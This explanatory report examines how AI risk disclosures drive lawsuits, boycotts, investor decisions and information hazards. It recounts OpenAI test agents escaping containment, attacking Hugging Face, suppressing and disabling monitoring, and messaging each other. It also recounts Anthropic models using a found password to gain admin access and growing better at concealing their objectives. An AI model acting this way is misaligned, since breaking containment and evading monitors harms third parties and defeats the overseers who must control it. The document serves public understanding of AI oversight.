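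By early September Bonta had opened a formal investigation into OpenAI. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). At the end of the month he served the company with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He filed the lawsuit in San Francisco on 16 November.

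### Two general laws

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* uses two laws that were not written for AI. One of them, the Unfair Competition Law, bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured customers and the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant watch, when it had evidence that its safeguards were too weak. To win on this point, he has to show that OpenAI's statements were misleading, but not that anyone was injured.

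The other law concerns public nuisance, meaning something that harms or endangers a whole community. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer. Nuisance law began with problems such as blocked roads and foul smells, but California courts have applied it to companies that promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. Bonta will have to persuade a judge that the law also covers a way of testing software.

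The complaint's title page cites these two laws and not SB 53. SB 53 could still matter to the case, because breaking another law may also count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. But the general laws suit Bonta better in some ways. SB 53's rules on misleading statements concern catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, so OpenAI could argue that they don't cover a break-in that killed nobody. SB 53 also provides for fines, whereas Bonta wants a court order making OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

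The order would probably matter more than the penalty. Smalley (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. The two named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, so if the court counted 80 violations against each, the total would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted a violation for every customer who saw a misleading statement.

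### More than 80 incidents

Bonta alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) more than 80 times during testing. He also alleges that the agents attacked databases of widely used code and foreign government databases holding health information, and gained administrator-level access to some of OpenAI's own critical systems.

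How serious the figure is depends on what counts as losing control. A model that gets past one network restriction and a model that breaks into another company could each count as one incident. On 28 July OpenAI wrote that it had found no other activity as severe or as large in scale as the Hugging Face intrusion. That statement could be true even if OpenAI had lost control 80 times, as long as the other incidents were smaller and less severe.

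Bonta attributes the figure to what OpenAI told his office, not to anything it published. An investigator who can ask questions may therefore learn more than a reader who has to wait for the next report. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing him, alleging that it answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders. If so, he received little that the public could not already read.

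OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told reporters that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem and would continue to work constructively with Bonta's office. He pointed to its technical report, an independent report it had commissioned, stronger safeguards, and its notices to affected organisations. He also objected that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

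That objection has some support. METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). But a weakness common in the industry would not excuse OpenAI if it had misled the public about its own safeguards. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

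### OpenAI's publications as evidence

Bonta uses OpenAI's publications against it, quoting its assurances about safety to argue that it misled people and citing its admissions to show that the danger is real. For example, Boone reports that Bonta refers to OpenAI's October report that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, and to research it published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

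A company's public statements are convenient evidence because nobody has to prove that the company made them. The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI in June 2026, before the Hugging Face incident, accusing it of releasing a product it knew could harm consumers. In its complaint, Florida bases its allegations about OpenAI's public statements on "personal knowledge" and all its other allegations on "information and belief."

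The most damaging admissions may be those in OpenAI's technical report on the incident, which describes several warning signs before the break-in that the 21 July announcement did not mention. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent reaching the internet when it was not allowed to. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a hacking test in which agents were leaving messages for each other, and the staff on duty decided they did not need to stop it. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal software service. It closed the gaps it knew about and resumed hacking tests two days later. OpenAI now accepts that some of these signals could have led it to respond sooner.

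These facts help Bonta argue that the attack was foreseeable, but some of them also help OpenAI. Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to the technical report, OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its staff made the connection the next day, when they contacted Hugging Face about stolen passwords and keys. A judge can compare Bonta's account with OpenAI's because OpenAI published a detailed one.

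### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped the hacking tests on 20 July, the day before it told the public. By 25 July it had also stopped training and running the research model. It then began to rebuild the way it isolates and watches models during testing. According to the technical report:

- High-risk tests can no longer connect to the internet, directly or through another system, although some can use a controlled service that stores web content.
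- The models run behind two separate layers of network controls, so that one fault should not be enough to let them out.
- Monitoring systems read the models' written reasoning and look for signs of deception, cheating or sabotage. OpenAI's goal is for them to notify staff within 30 minutes.
- If staff cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of an urgent alert, they are expected to pause the work.

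OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. It made this estimate after it knew what to look for, so the monitoring might work less well against an unfamiliar kind of escape.

In August OpenAI also slowed its training. It announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, while it tested its defences and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026) that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models.

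Around 22 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had previously opposed. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reported two of its proposals in *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту*. Developers would have to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and testing, and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI cited "recent incidents" as a reason. It described its approach as "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that can later become a national standard.

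The request is unusual, but it may not have cost OpenAI much, because the company was already building the monitoring it wanted the law to require. A new rule would mainly have raised costs for competitors without it. Neither proposal would make developers publish more. OpenAI made the request only nine days before the California Legislature's deadline for passing bills that year, and no amendment appears to have followed.

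### What did publication add?

All of this came after OpenAI's announcement, but the announcement may not have caused it. The break-in would have had consequences even if OpenAI had said nothing. The table shows who knew about each event when it happened.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission | An OpenAI team |
| 27 June | Staff investigate an alert and let the test continue | Some OpenAI staff |
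| 11–13 July | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects the intrusion but not its source |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | The public, but not whose models were involved |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its tests with the intrusion | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |

Without OpenAI's announcement, the public and the police would still have known that an AI system had attacked Hugging Face. They might well have learned that it was OpenAI's, because Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. After 20 July, OpenAI could have kept its role secret only if Hugging Face had stayed silent. The announcement probably revealed OpenAI's role sooner than someone else would have. By admitting its role, OpenAI also avoided what could have been a long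 argument about blame.

Publication probably made the biggest difference to the evidence of what OpenAI knew beforehand, because nobody outside the company could have pieced together the earlier warnings. Hugging Face could see what the models did on its own systems, but not which alerts OpenAI's staff had looked at in June. Bonta might have uncovered this with a subpoena, but he would have had to know what to ask for, and by his own account OpenAI gave him little.

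Publication is harder to credit for the changes in testing. OpenAI stopped the tests before it announced anything, and any company would have reason to repair a system that its own models had taken over. The August slowdown may also have had another cause. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* describes it as OpenAI applying its own safety framework, because the next model was close to the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI had already tightened controls in June, before the public knew of any break-in, when its models neared the top level for biology.

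Public attention may still have affected how far OpenAI went. A company that has described its new controls in public will be embarrassed if they fail, and investigators can quote the description. But only people inside OpenAI could say whether, without that pressure, it would have paused for two weeks, one week or not at all.

The incident does not appear to have produced the FRONTIER Act, although the bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI's announcement. They had already circulated an earlier draft, and two days is too little time to write a detailed system of audits and licensed evaluators. New York had also passed its law the previous year. The incident gave supporters of these rules a vivid example to use in debate, but the bill was still in committee in early December.

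When the lawsuit was filed, at least eight states had already sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users, by Boone's count. Those cases were unrelated to Hugging Face, but they showed that attorneys general were willing to take on the company, which may have made Bonta's decision easier.

Anthropic is a rough comparison, because it also disclosed break-ins by its own models that July. Bonta's lawsuit names only OpenAI, so disclosure alone does not explain why he sued. Anthropic's models had internet access because of a set-up mistake, whereas OpenAI's got past the controls meant to contain them. OpenAI had also missed several warnings and, according to Bonta, resisted his investigation. Other developers could conclude that they should cooperate with investigators, or that they should keep fewer written records.

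### The petition over OpenAI's restructuring

Campaigners had won concessions from OpenAI the year before using a very different kind of information. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later set up a business that the nonprofit controlled. In December 2024 it announced a plan that would have ended that control. A coalition of nonprofits and other groups, later known as EyesOnOpenAI, asked Bonta to investigate and go to court.

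Their *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* relies on charity law. People who give money to a charity, and taxpayers who subsidise it, are entitled to have its assets used for its stated purpose. The attorney general enforces this on the public's behalf. The petitioners cite a 1964 decision, *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, to show that Bonta has this power. They also argue that it covers OpenAI, even though OpenAI is registered in Delaware, because the nonprofit built up its assets in California and has its main office there.

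To make this argument, the coalition needed to know the nonprofit's legal purpose, what it owned and what the company planned to do with it, but not how dangerous OpenAI's models were. US charities must disclose much of this publicly. The promise at issue was also old and written down, so OpenAI could not revise it as easily as a safety framework.

In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control, and said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October both attorneys general allowed a modified restructuring in which the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's directors. Shopifreaks reports that the binding agreement with Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, also required security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model.

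The petition was only one source of pressure. Officials in both states had begun to look at the plan before the coalition filed its petition, and other groups, former employees and Elon Musk were also fighting the plan. The coalition did not get everything it wanted, since OpenAI still became a more conventional company in which outsiders can own shares. The pressure worked because OpenAI needed the two attorneys general not to block the deal, so they could ask for something in return, much as bank regulators can when two banks want to merge.

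EyesOnOpenAI kept campaigning after the agreement. In May 2026 it wrote to Bonta again, this time citing Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which a jury had just rejected because he had waited too long to file it. The coalition asked Bonta to investigate OpenAI's contract with the chipmaker Cerebras and to find out whether the company had withheld details from his office, according to ArcaMax. Bonta had less leverage by then because OpenAI had already completed the restructuring, but he could still investigate whether it was complying with the agreement.

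### A letter with more than 30,000 signatures

A public warning needs an official who can act on it, however many people support it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that called on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree. More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The labs carried on, and no government imposed the pause.

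The letter may have helped in other ways. It received worldwide press coverage, and politicians paid more attention to AI risk in the following months, although the release of GPT-4 in the same month as the letter could explain much of this. But the letter had no clear route to changing the law. It gave reasons to worry about future systems but no new facts about a company's conduct. It was addressed to every lab and government, so no single official had to answer it, and no existing law gave an official the power to order what it asked for.

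The 2024 letter in which AI company employees asked for a "right to warn" had far fewer signatures but made a narrower request. SB 53 gave some employees part of that protection the following year. California legislators had already been working on whistleblower rules, so it is hard to know how much the letter contributed. But its request was much easier to write into a bill than a worldwide pause would have been.

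### What turns information into legal action

To act on a disclosure, an official usually needs a fact that falls under an existing law. In the Hugging Face case, Bonta could cite an attack on a named company and argue that public assurances were misleading. A developer's estimate that the risk from its models is "low" would have given him much weaker grounds to act.

A clear breach of a specific rule could also be enough, but a breach can be hard to prove. The Midas Project's February complaint against OpenAI could have become the first test of SB 53 and exposed the company to millions of dollars in fines, as Nolan reported. But the complaint depended on disputed wording, and nobody outside OpenAI had been harmed. Nine months later it had no publicly known result, whereas Bonta sued over Hugging Face in less than four months. An attorney general with limited staff has good reason to choose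 the case a judge will understand more easily.

Officials with legal power can also get information that a developer has not published. The coalition could use public records to ask for an investigation, but it could not make OpenAI hand over internal documents. Bonta can ask a court to do that if OpenAI keeps resisting his subpoenas. A disclosure that omits a lot can therefore still help an investigator if it reveals enough to justify asking for more.

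New laws take longer because a legislature has to agree on both what went wrong and what the rule should be. Incidents are most likely to help a bill that is already drafted. Bonta does not have to wait for a new law. If he wins, a judge could order OpenAI to change how it contains and monitors its models during testing, even though neither Congress nor the California Legislature has set standards for this. The order would bind only OpenAI, so its competitors could keep testing as they do now.

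## Can people choose safer AI products, employers or investments with what is published?

Customers, job-seekers and investors can act without waiting for a court or a legislature, but published risk information has had little visible effect on their choices. Many people deleted ChatGPT in early 2026 because of political donations and a military contract, not because of a system card. In November, investors paid more for Anthropic's shares than the company had expected, about three weeks after it told them that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

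### Private choices and shared risks

Someone who picks a safer chatbot may avoid bad medical advice or a leak of personal data, but they barely reduce their exposure to a catastrophe, which can harm both customers and non-customers.

Suppose a careless developer and a careful one have 100 million users each. Every year, bad advice seriously harms one in 1,000 of the careless developer's users and one in 2,000 of the careful developer's. The careless developer also has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the careful one has a 1% chance. A user who switches to the careful developer halves their own risk from bad advice. But both companies are still operating, so the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is still about 3%.

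The switch might reduce that figure slightly, because the careless developer has lost a customer. If each developer's risk were proportional to its number of users, one switch would lower the total by one in ten billion. Even if ten million people switched, the total would fall by only 0.1 percentage points, and people who had not switched would benefit just as much.

Concern for others can make switching worthwhile. If the catastrophe would harm a billion people, lowering its probability by one in ten billion prevents harm to a tenth of a person on average, which is 200 times the benefit the user gets from better advice. This assumes that a developer becomes less dangerous as it loses customers, but a company that is short of money might cut its safety team.

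### Comparing chatbots

A consumer who wanted to compare two AI models by their system cards would have to read two long documents that describe different tests. If one model refused 99% of dangerous requests and the other refused 97%, the second could still be safer, because its developer may have used harder requests. The risk ratings don't help either, since OpenAI and Anthropic rate different things.

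The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index condenses extensive evidence into letter grades that anyone can compare quickly. But a grade for a whole company cannot help a parent choose between two of its products, and it combines concerns that different people weigh differently. The highest grade in the July 2026 edition was a C+, so buyers could not choose a developer with a good grade. The institute also campaigns for limits on AI, so a company with a low grade has grounds to question its neutrality.

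An AI safety grade might have more influence if app stores displayed it next to the download button, as restaurants display hygiene grades on their doors.

### The campaign to leave ChatGPT

The QuitGPT campaign started with a public record of political donations rather than AI risks. According to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, activists organised it after learning that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a group that supports President Trump. The organisers reported more than 17,000 early pledges from people who had cancelled their subscriptions or intended to.

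The campaign grew much larger at the end of February. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it would not let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. The Pentagon had agreed to limits similar to Anthropic's, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026), but many users were still angry. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the contract "opportunistic and sloppy".

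The table gives estimates from Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use. The daily and weekly figures come from *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), and the yearly ones come from *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (Shopifreaks, 2026).

| What Sensor Tower measured | Change |
|---|---|
| US uninstalls of ChatGPT, Saturday 28 February | Up 295% from the day before |
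| US daily users, the same Saturday | Down 13% from the day before |
| US daily users, early the next week | Down 2% from a week earlier |
| Daily users worldwide, Monday 2 March | Up 3% from the day before |
| Uninstalls in March | Up 413% from a year earlier |
| Uninstalls in April | Up 132% from a year earlier |

A 295% rise means about four times as many people deleted the app as on the day before, but without the starting number, it doesn't show how many customers OpenAI lost. Some of Saturday's 13% drop may reflect lighter use at weekends, since the weekly comparison shows a fall of only 2%.

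The effect on Anthropic was easier to see. Claude reached the top of Apple's US app rankings, and Fortune (2026) reported that Claude's free active users had grown by more than 60% since the start of the year. But ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's, so a large increase in Anthropic's users could be a minor loss for OpenAI.

QuitGPT claimed 2.5 million participants, but that total includes people who only pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of their boycott online, according to Fox 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. If all of them had left, OpenAI would have lost about 0.3% of its 900 million weekly users. Alberto, in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, estimated that ten million cancellations would cost the company about $10 million a month. Over a year, that would be roughly 0.4% of the $30 billion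 in revenue OpenAI was aiming for in 2026.

The effect also seems to have faded. Uninstalls in April were still far above the previous year's level, but ChatGPT had many more users. Feedbagel's *ChatGPT growth slows as uninstalls surge ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* puts the growth in monthly users at 168%. If that figure covers the same twelve months, the average user was slightly less likely to delete the app than a year earlier.

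ChatGPT was already losing market share before the Pentagon deal. Alberto reports that its share of the US mobile market fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026, while Google's Gemini rose from 14.7% to 25.2% and xAI's Grok rose from 1.6% to 15.2%. Grok gained more than Gemini even though xAI had tied for last place in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. Most people who switched that year were evidently not looking for the most open developer.

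Supporters of the boycott can point out that it was quick and easy to join. The historian Rutger Bregman argued that earlier boycotts succeeded when they had a clear target and people had good alternatives, and QuitGPT had both. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) treats Claude's surge as a sign that Anthropic's safety mission may fit its commercial interests better than critics had assumed. Sensor Tower found that specific events often prompt people to switch assistants, according to The American Bazaar. A developer's periodic risk report is less likely to make people switch, unless it describes an event they can understand and another company looks clearly better.

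### Business customers and insurers

A bank or hospital has more reason than a consumer to study a system card, and may have staff who can understand one. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic seeks business customers by emphasising safety. By Alberto's figures, Anthropic's share of business spending on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in early 2026, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%. A reputation for safety may have helped, but Anthropic also led OpenAI in coding by 54% to 21%, and companies can see for themselves whether a coding tool works.

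Customers seemed to give more weight to model quality than to safety disclosures in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI admitted in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Yet according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic struggled that quarter relative to OpenAI and others, largely because of the quality of the companies' models. Anthropic had also disclosed break-ins of its own in July, so even a customer who cared about containment had no obvious reason to prefer it.

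Customers could also use a risk document to negotiate, for example by demanding that a developer tell them about incidents within a day. Most of these contracts are private, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a system card affected the terms. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic has told investors its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases or ask for extra contractual protections. Bad news about a developer can therefore affect its contracts, but this news was about a political and legal fight, not a model's test results.

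Insurers could use risk information to charge careless developers higher premiums. This works best for losses that are frequent enough to estimate and small enough for insurers to pay. Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, could cover.

Suppose a developer has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The damage averages $1 billion a year, which a large developer could afford as a premium. But the insurer would have to pay $1 trillion if the event happened. It would also have no record of similar events from which to tell whether the chance was one in 1,000 or one in 100, so it might charge a tenth of the right premium without knowing it.

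### Choosing an employer

A worried researcher has more influence than a customer because developers depend on a small number of skilled researchers. Anthropic lists the loss of key staff among the risks to its business, and Alberto observes that when people leave OpenAI for a competitor, they weaken one company and strengthen another.

In September 2026 a researcher quit Anthropic, warning that frontier labs were "gambling with our lives". One of his colleagues then put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*. As insiders, both could form a view without the company's published reports, and they gave the public information that people could not have found in a system card.

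Their statements also put pressure on Anthropic to be frank with investors. Before the company published its prospectus, The State of AI pointed out that if the prospectus underplayed the danger, a current researcher would be on record contradicting it.

Published documents are more useful to applicants, who cannot see inside a company before they join. Nobody knows how many have turned down a job because of what they read, since people who decline an offer rarely announce their reasons. Even a well-informed applicant may struggle to decide, because refusing to work for a careless developer deprives it of a skilled person, but the job may go to someone who worries less about safety.

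### What companies tell investors about AI

Publicly traded US companies must disclose "material" information, meaning facts that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. They report major events on Form 8-K, normally within four business days. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) collected 7,856 8-K filings about AI from 1,741 companies, covering November 2022 to September 2025. An AI model classified the tone of the 7,440 filings that had enough text, labelling 66.6% positive, 18.4% negative and 15.1% neutral.

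Those percentages alone don't show that companies were hiding bad news. Companies use the form to announce deals and financial results, which often sound positive, and the labels don't measure how positive each filing was. The stronger evidence of a gap is that companies rarely mentioned safety in these filings. Annual reports were not much more informative. More than half of the 500 largest US companies listed AI as a risk in 2024, but Strauss and colleagues cite research showing that even well-known companies discussed it in superficial, standard language.

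The filings also contain little about frontier developers. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft each made only a handful, and OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies, so they were exempt from these reporting duties. Strauss and colleagues want large private companies to face the same rules and the 8-K to include a special item for AI incidents.

They propose testing whether an incident meaningfully affected the company's operations, customers, legal compliance or finances. This would help investors, but a developer might not have to report a model that badly harmed strangers if the harm had little effect on the company. In a separate essay, *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) argue that corporate filings should cover the risks created by commercial competition and leave out stories of a runaway superintelligence.

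### Anthropic's prospectus

A year later, Anthropic included both kinds of risk in the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. The risk section takes up 93 of the 335 pages. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words in that section, compared with 15,600 in the equivalent section of Meta's filing.

Anthropic told investors that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one incident, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed system settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. It also warned that models were getting better at concealing their objectives, which could make it harder to measure how well they follow their makers' intentions.

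Mowshowitz read the same document and concluded that Anthropic had played down the danger considerably. He writes that it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most misalignment problems as ordinary business matters. Both descriptions can be accurate. A company's lawyers have good reason to list every conceivable risk, because shareholders may sue over an omission, but a very long list can make the gravest risk look like one of many.

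Investors still bought Anthropic's shares. The company sold them at $83 each, above its expected range of $70 to $78, and increased the number on offer from 825 million to 980 million. Krudy (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* that the sale raised $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The doubts Krudy quotes are about whether the price was too high and how well Anthropic could fend off competitors, not about catastrophe.

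This does not prove that investors ignored the warnings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, so the prospectus may have told them little new. Nobody can know what the shares would have sold for without the warnings. Still, investors had less reason to react than the length of the list suggests. Avoiding Anthropic's shares does not make an investor safer from a catastrophe, and the money saved would be worthless if humanity died out. An investor who thinks only about returns can therefore disregard extinction and value the shares on the good outcomes.

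Smaller disasters matter more to a share price, because investors would survive to bear the losses. Anthropic warned that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, so investors can't fully avoid this risk by choosing the most careful developer. They also can't easily change how Anthropic behaves, because Mowshowitz says the founders will largely control the company through a special class of share.

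OpenAI has not published a prospectus of this kind, so investors who want to compare the two companies' warnings have only one prospectus to read. In September it paused its plans to sell shares to the public. *OpenAI Won't Go Public This Year Amid Rising Fears About AI* (Barmann, 2026) links that decision to growing public alarm, but the company may have had other reasons, since it had reportedly missed its revenue targets.

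### Could a few large buyers be enough?

Markets can improve even if most people don't read what developers publish. A developer sells much the same model to everyone, so if a few well-informed customers insist on a safeguard, the others may get it too. Economists call this the informed-minority argument.

Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year, and customers who provide 5% of that will leave unless it adds a safeguard costing $200 million. Without the safeguard, it would lose $1 billion in revenue. If 30% of that revenue is profit, it would lose $300 million in profit, so adding the safeguard is cheaper. The other customers also benefit, even if they haven't read anything the developer disclosed.

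Anthropic's dependence on a few customers suggests that large buyers do have this power. Those customers, which include Microsoft and SpaceX, provide a large part of its revenue, and the company warned investors that losing even one could hurt its finances.

But a developer can give demanding customers special terms and leave everyone else with the standard product. Anthropic already sells one model as two products with different levels of protection. Large buyers may also want protection from different dangers than the public does. A bank benefits directly from preventing leaks of its customers' data, but it gains little more than anyone else if a developer makes its models less useful for building weapons. Some of the risk also comes from models that no customer buys, such as the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

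A powerful buyer can even push a developer to accept fewer limits. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic kept its limits but lost the contract and has had to fight the designation in court.

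## When can publishing risk information do harm?

An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information, such as a method for making a weapon. The best-supported reason for withholding some risk information is that publishing it can help an attacker. Critics also fear that publication will speed up competitors, make unsafe models look safe, discourage developers from looking for problems, or frighten people, but the evidence for these harms is weaker. In December 2026, a public warning caused alarm even though it left out nearly all the details.

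### Helping an attacker

Someone planning an attack can use a risk disclosure to learn the method, which model has the weakest safeguards, or simply that the attack is possible and worth attempting.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI tests, faced this question when it measured how well models resist jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get past a model's safeguards. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) gives each system an overall grade, but it reports results by type of hazard and type of attack only for all the systems combined. A table of which attacks worked on which system would have helped an attacker choose a target. MLCommons treated every decision to publish as irreversible and considered the worst realistic harm instead of the typical one.

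Defenders need the information too, which is the usual argument for publishing it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, so Anthropic could let other cryptographers examine the work at little risk. Deciding whether to publish is harder when people rely on the vulnerable system every day.

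### The cryptography statement

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms, describe their methods or give the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's post-quantum standards, newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers.

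People could act on this without knowing more. An organisation could switch to the new standards sooner, as both companies said they would do by mid-2027. Most individuals had even less to do. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that people whose devices update automatically would get the protection without doing anything (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

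Two families of algorithms, RSA and elliptic curves, secure much of the web. Engineers at a bank that uses both needed more information, because they could not tell which to replace first. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that the only statement from NIST, the US standards agency, named no algorithms and left it unclear whether the problem involved quantum computers at all.

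The public had to take the companies' word that the weaknesses were real, that no attack was close and that the new standards were safe. Whitehouse also said that the discovery was new and valid, but he had learned of it from US officials through classified channels. Outsiders can check such a claim only if they have the details. A cryptographer's blog post about Anthropic's July findings, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), explains that when an attack recovers secret keys within hours, its discoverer can share the code for anyone to run. If the attack only makes a very slow method somewhat faster, experts have to study the proof and, even when a computer has checked it, make sure that it proves the right claim.

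Readers could still infer some of what was withheld. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect US government systems, published advice on moving to the new standards. That same day Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, compared it with the agency's usual recommendations. He concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought, while RSA might do as a stopgap. He may be wrong, but attackers can read the same advice. Defenders need to know what to replace, and attackers can use that information to decide where to look for weaknesses.

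### Spurring competitors

A developer that announces a new ability shows its competitors that they can achieve it too, and may make them fear falling behind. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, considers what companies could disclose before they train a model. If a company published its training dates, competitors might change their plans to beat it. Charnock and colleagues have a similar worry about companies disclosing how much computing power they use internally.

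These are predictions, and neither paper documents a case of a risk disclosure making a competitor speed up. The cryptography findings are weak evidence either way. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. Thieves could do this without a public announcement, although an announcement may tell them what to look for. OpenAI and Anthropic also found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a capable competitor could find them without reading about them.

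A risk disclosure often adds little to what competitors already know, because developers advertise their models' test scores to win customers. Disclosure does harm mainly when it explains how a model gained an ability. If a developer reports that its model's success rate in hacking tests has doubled, the public learns about the danger. Naming the training method that caused the increase would show competitors what to try, with almost no benefit to the public.

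Companies could instead share safety information only with each other, but Belfield notes that privately exchanging commercially sensitive facts can raise problems under competition law. Publishing the facts, or passing them through a government or another third party, can reduce those problems. Disclosure can also make companies compete to be safer. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer may improve its internal safeguards if a competitor has publicly shown better ones.

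### False reassurance

People who have read neither a long system card nor the outside review that comes with it may take the two documents as proof of safety. This is plausible, but nobody appears to have measured how often it happens with AI documents.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes several levels of publicity for a review that outsiders carry out inside a developer. At one level, the evaluators announce which company they reviewed, why and when, but not what they found. Readers cannot tell whether the evaluators found a serious problem or whether the company fixed it, but the company could still mention the review in its advertising.

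An average can also mislead. A model that resists every attack in nine categories but only half of those in a tenth, covering biological weapons, would score 95% overall if each category counted equally. MLCommons has a good reason to withhold the scores for each category, but withholding them makes such a weakness harder to see. It also withheld them because it could not yet give a margin of error, and without one, small differences between systems might have looked meaningful.

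Readers may also mistake a safeguard for a lack of ability. A model may fail to answer dangerous questions because it lacks the information or because its developer has instructed it to refuse. The second reason is less reassuring, since someone may get around the instruction. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that evaluators can tell the difference if the developer shows them how it has set up the model.

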